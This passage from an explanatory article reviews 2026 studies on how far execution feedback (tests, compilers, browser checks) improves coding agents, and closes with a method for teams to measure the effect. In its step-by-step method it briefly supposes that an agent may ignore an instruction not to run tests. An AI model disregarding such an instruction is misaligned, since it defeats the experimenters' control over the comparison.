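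The other explanation is that feedback often didn't lead to a correct fix. Between 54 and 66 percent of the Claude Code and Codex runs involved a single edit, whether or not the agent could run code. Claude Code ran tests after editing in 80 of the tasks it failed under both rules, and its tests passed at least once in 65 of those 80. Codex's tests passed at least once in all 52 such tasks. These agents had feedback, but their own tests missed problems that the hidden tests caught.

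The experiment provides only limited evidence about Cherny's tip. The researchers removed the project's existing tests and stopped the agents from writing their own, but they never tried giving an agent a better check. The quality of the tests mattered in ExecCritic, where good tests helped and poor ones did harm.

Execution can also make results worse. Across the three agents, it turned 29 failures into successes and 24 successes into failures. OpenCode did best with a single test run. With no limit, test output filled its 65,000-token context window, and the number of tasks for which it produced any patch fell from 150 to 106. On the 13 SWE-bench Verified tasks whose official fix changed at least four separate places, Claude Code resolved six without execution and three with it. Thirteen tasks are too few to rely on, but the result doesn't support the idea that execution helps most on complicated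 bugs.

### Agents that wrote more or fewer tests

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) addresses the narrower question of whether it helps for an agent to write new test files as it works. It analyses 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, all with mini-SWE-agent, a simple research agent.

In the first 3,000 runs, six models each attempted all 500 tasks with a prompt that briefly recommended testing edge cases. GPT-5.2 wrote test files in only 2.4 percent of tasks and solved 71.8 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them in 83.6 percent and solved 74.4 percent, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them in 97.6 percent and solved 63.4 percent. A model can score well while rarely writing tests, but the models differ in too many other ways for these figures to show whether writing tests helps.

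The researchers then changed the prompt for four of the models. They told the two that wrote fewer test files to write at least one, and told two that wrote many to write none.

| Model | New instruction | Solved before | Solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a test file | 359 | 359 | +9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a test file | 371 | 366 | −4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no test files | 317 | 304 | −49% |
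| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no test files | 300 | 291 | −33% |

None of the changes in the number of tasks solved was significant. Token use changed significantly for three of the four models, but not for Gemini. Kimi solved 13 fewer tasks but used about half as many input tokens, which many users would consider a good trade.

It might not be such a good trade, though. The 95 percent confidence interval for Kimi runs from a loss of 6.4 points to a gain of 1.2, so the true loss could be as large as 32 tasks in 500. Chen and colleagues warn that their results don't show the cheaper runs are equally effective. They also ran each prompt only once per task, and some of the original runs used a slightly different version of the agent.

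The contents of the test files help explain why they made so little difference. Per task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 statements that printed a value and only five that compared a value with a requirement. The other models whose files the researchers examined also printed more than they compared. When a program only prints a number, the agent has to judge it, as Claude Code did with the $93 in Noam Brown's poker solver. An agent told to write no test files could still run the project's own tests, so the study measures the value of extra test files, not of checking in general.

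*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 19 agents over 9,374 runs and found that agents that spent a larger share of their steps on validation tended to solve more tasks (correlation 0.50). This may not mean that checking helps, because the better agents mostly ran better models, which may test more. One agent, Trae with the model Doubao, resolved 78 percent of its tasks while spending 0.1 percent of its steps on validation.

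Some of the checks that agents run are also redundant. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with and without a written plan that they updated as they worked. For the stronger models, the plan mainly reduced repeated checks after an edit, which lowered the cost but barely changed the success rate.

Newer models such as GPT-5.6-sol have surpassed all the models in the two main experiments. A check could help better models less, because they make fewer mistakes, or more, because they may make better use of a failure message.

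### Work that the model can't predict

Both experiments used bug fixes in well-known Python projects such as Django. The models were probably trained on much of that code and years of discussion about it. A model with that much exposure to a project can often predict a test's result, in which case running the test adds little.

Lin and colleagues considered whether their agents were remembering the official fixes. Claude Code wrote identical patches with and without execution in only 24 percent of tasks, which suggests that it wasn't. They also point out that the training data for OpenCode's model predates SWE-bench Verified, but the benchmark is a selection of older issues whose fixes were already public, which weakens this evidence.

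The results look very different when the work is unfamiliar. *CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on writing static-analysis checkers, programs that look for a particular kind of fault in code without running it. For each of 300 tasks, the agent received a real security fix and had to write a checker that reported the fault in the old code but not in the repaired code. The checker also had to avoid false alarms elsewhere in the project. Few programmers ever write such a checker, and each one has to fit into a large existing analysis tool.

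The agent, OpenCode with DeepSeek V4 Pro, passed 39.7 percent of the tasks when it could see the results of building and running its checker, and 13.3 percent when the researchers hid those results. It passed about three times as many tasks with the results visible, which is the top of Cherny's range.

The check in this experiment was unusually informative. The agent could run its checker on the old and the repaired code and see whether it told the two versions apart, which was the main condition for success. With this feedback, 91 percent of its checkers did so, compared with 42 percent without it.

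Even so, feedback may not explain all of the improvement. He and colleagues warn that the 39.7 percent figure comes from an earlier run under somewhat different conditions. Their pass criteria also include a language model's judgment of how the agent worked. Without that requirement and a rule about finishing normally, the rates were 48.7 and 20.3 percent, a ratio of 2.4. When the agent had feedback but not the written guidance on how to build a checker, its pass rate fell to 8.3 percent. On an unfamiliar system, good documentation may matter at least as much as a feedback loop.

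More feedback also helps only agents that can use it. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) describes tests in Brainfuck and Befunge-98, two deliberately awkward programming languages. Agents could run their programs 3, 5, 15, 30 or an unlimited number of times per problem. Extra runs helped Claude Opus 4.6 in both languages and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Befunge-98. Agents that solved almost no problems with three runs still solved almost none with many more.

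A check can also greatly reduce one kind of error without doing much for the rest. In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026), giving models a compiler cut syntax errors by 75 percent and references to undefined names by 87 percent. But the programs were no closer to the reference solutions, so the compiler mainly helped the models write programs that would run.

### Interfaces

Cherny's example was a web interface, where an agent can't easily predict from the code what a user will see. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Coding with Eyes* with 984 desktop programs that agents had to recreate from screenshots and a description. All results below are for the model Gemini 3 Flash.

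| Method | Programs that passed every step | Visual score (0 to 1) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 21.7% | 0.43 | $0.015 |
| Repairs using text feedback only | 24.8% | 0.52 | $0.135 |
| Repairs after also using the program and seeing it | 28.3% | 0.56 | $0.206 |

Letting the system see and click on the program improved its results by 3.5 points over using only error messages and other text. Compared with a single attempt, the whole process produced 1.3 times as many working programs at 14 times the cost. The share of programs that didn't start fell from 25 to 4 percent because, as with the compiler, the most basic faults were the easiest to remove.

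*AnimWeb-Bench* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found an even smaller gain from looking at the result. It asked agents to recreate animated web pages from a video. When Codex could record its page and compare the recording with the original, its scores for movement rose by 4 to 7 percent, but its scores for static appearance hardly changed.

A different instruction helped Codex more. It had been shrinking frames from the video and viewing about nine at a time. When the researchers told it to also look at each frame at full size, its movement scores rose by 12 to 16 percent and its appearance scores by 7 to 22 percent. They wrote that instruction after studying Codex's mistakes on the same pages, so it might help less on other pages. But the result suggests that an agent can gain more from studying the request than from checking its answer.

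Larger gains usually come from systems that change several things at once. *Rendering-in-the-Loop* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports raising a small model's score on interactive web pages from 40 to 58 percent. That system also included three things that few users have together: extra training for the model, a stronger model to criticise its work, and a system that replayed the exact clicks the finished page had to support.

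### Comparing the results with Cherny's figure

The table applies both definitions to five experiments. The web-application row uses the agent-led method from Liang and colleagues' study, in which the agent decides when to test. The percentages in that row are average scores, so "failures" there means the part of the full score that the applications did not earn.

| Experiment | Without the check | With the check | Successes multiplied by | Failures divided by |
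|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues: bug fixes, Claude Code | 63.5% | 65.5% | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| ExecCritic: bug fixes, GPT-5.6-sol | 81.5% | 85.7% | 1.05 | 1.29 |
| Liu, Huang and colleagues: desktop programs, Gemini 3 Flash | 21.7% | 28.3% | 1.30 | 1.09 |
| Liang and colleagues: web applications, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.8% | 91.5% | 1.35 | 3.79 |
| He and colleagues: static-analysis checkers, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13.3% | 39.7% | 2.98 | 1.44 |

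Two of the five reach Cherny's range, each under a different definition. None reaches it under both.

The web application results give Cherny's figure its best support. He builds interfaces with a strong model that tests every change in a browser, and Liang and colleagues' experiment on web applications comes closest to that. When Sonnet or MiniMax tested its own work, the gap between its score and a perfect score shrank by a factor of 1.8 to 3.8, depending on the method. If Cherny meant that testing in a browser leaves him a half or a third as many faults to find, his figure is believable.

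There are good reasons not to apply it more widely. In the same study, Qwen gained little or nothing from testing its own work. Results on the ordinary bug fixes in the table, which are much of what programmers ask of an agent, improved by far less than a factor of two under either definition. Most of these comparisons also gave the agent with the check much more computation, so some of the gain might have come from letting it try again.

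The gain seems to depend on how much the check reveals that the model couldn't have worked out by reading. A browser shows an agent how its new page behaves, and an analysis tool shows whether an unfamiliar kind of program works at all. An agent may learn very little from a test it wrote from its own understanding of a familiar bug. "Two to three times" fairly describes the gain for some of the work that benefits most, but it is too high as a general estimate.

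### Measuring the effect on a team's own work

Benchmarks can't show where a particular project falls in that range, but a team can find out by giving an agent the same tasks with and without the check. Most agents already run any tests they find, so the useful comparison is usually between the current setup and that setup with a new check added.

1. Choose 40 recent tasks that resemble the work the team expects to do next, and restore the project and its history to their state before each one.
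2. Write down what counts as a correct result, including at least one test that the agent will never see. If the agent's own check also decides the score, the check will look better than it is.
3. Run each task both ways with the same model, prompt and spending limit. To test the effect of having no check at all, leave out the libraries that the tests need, since an agent may ignore an instruction not to run them.
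4. Have someone judge the results without knowing which setup produced them.
5. Record the cost, and the minutes a person spends on each result.

Suppose the team that maintains the booking program wants to know whether a browser test is worth adding. These are invented results for its 40 tasks:

| | Correct with the browser test | Wrong with the browser test |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct without it** | 21 | 3 |
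| **Wrong without it** | 9 | 7 |

The agent got 24 tasks right without the browser test and 30 with it, an increase by a factor of 1.25. Failures fell from 16 to 10, a factor of 1.6.

The 28 tasks with the same result both ways don't help the team decide. Of the other 12, nine came out better with the browser test and three came out worse. If the test made no real difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 15 percent of the time. With 80 tasks and the same proportions, the split would be 18 to six, and chance would produce one at least that uneven only about 2 percent of the time. Some results will always change from one run to the next. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to write test files, it solved 27 tasks it had failed before and failed 27 it had solved.

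The team should also compare the gain with its cost. If the browser test adds $1.20 to each run, 40 runs cost $48 more. They also produce six more correct results, so each extra correct result costs $8. That is cheap if a developer would otherwise spend half an hour finding and fixing each mistake.

For everyday work, Anthropic suggests tracking how often an agent's pull request passes the project's automated tests on the first attempt, how long a person spends reviewing each pull request, and the change failure rate, which is the share of changes that cause a problem once they are in use.

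It is better to assign new tasks at random to one setup or the other than to compare this month with last month, because a new model or an easier batch of work could explain the difference. Here is an invented example with 50 pull requests in each group:

| Measure | Without the browser test | With the browser test |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the automated tests first time | 30 (60%) | 45 (90%) |
| Median review time | 30 minutes | 24 minutes |
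| Caused a problem in use | 4 (8%) | 3 (6%) |

The number of changes that failed the automated tests fell from 20 to five. If those tests include the new browser test, the drop mostly confirms that the agent is running its check, not that quality improved fourfold, because the agent has already fixed whatever that test would catch.

The shorter reviews are more interesting, although reviewers may be less careful when they see that every test has passed. The change failure rate would show whether they were, but problems in use are rare, and a difference of one is too small to be evidence. Even if the browser test halved the rate from 8 to 4 percent, the team would need about 550 pull requests in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop. A small team will get an answer much sooner from the matched tasks.
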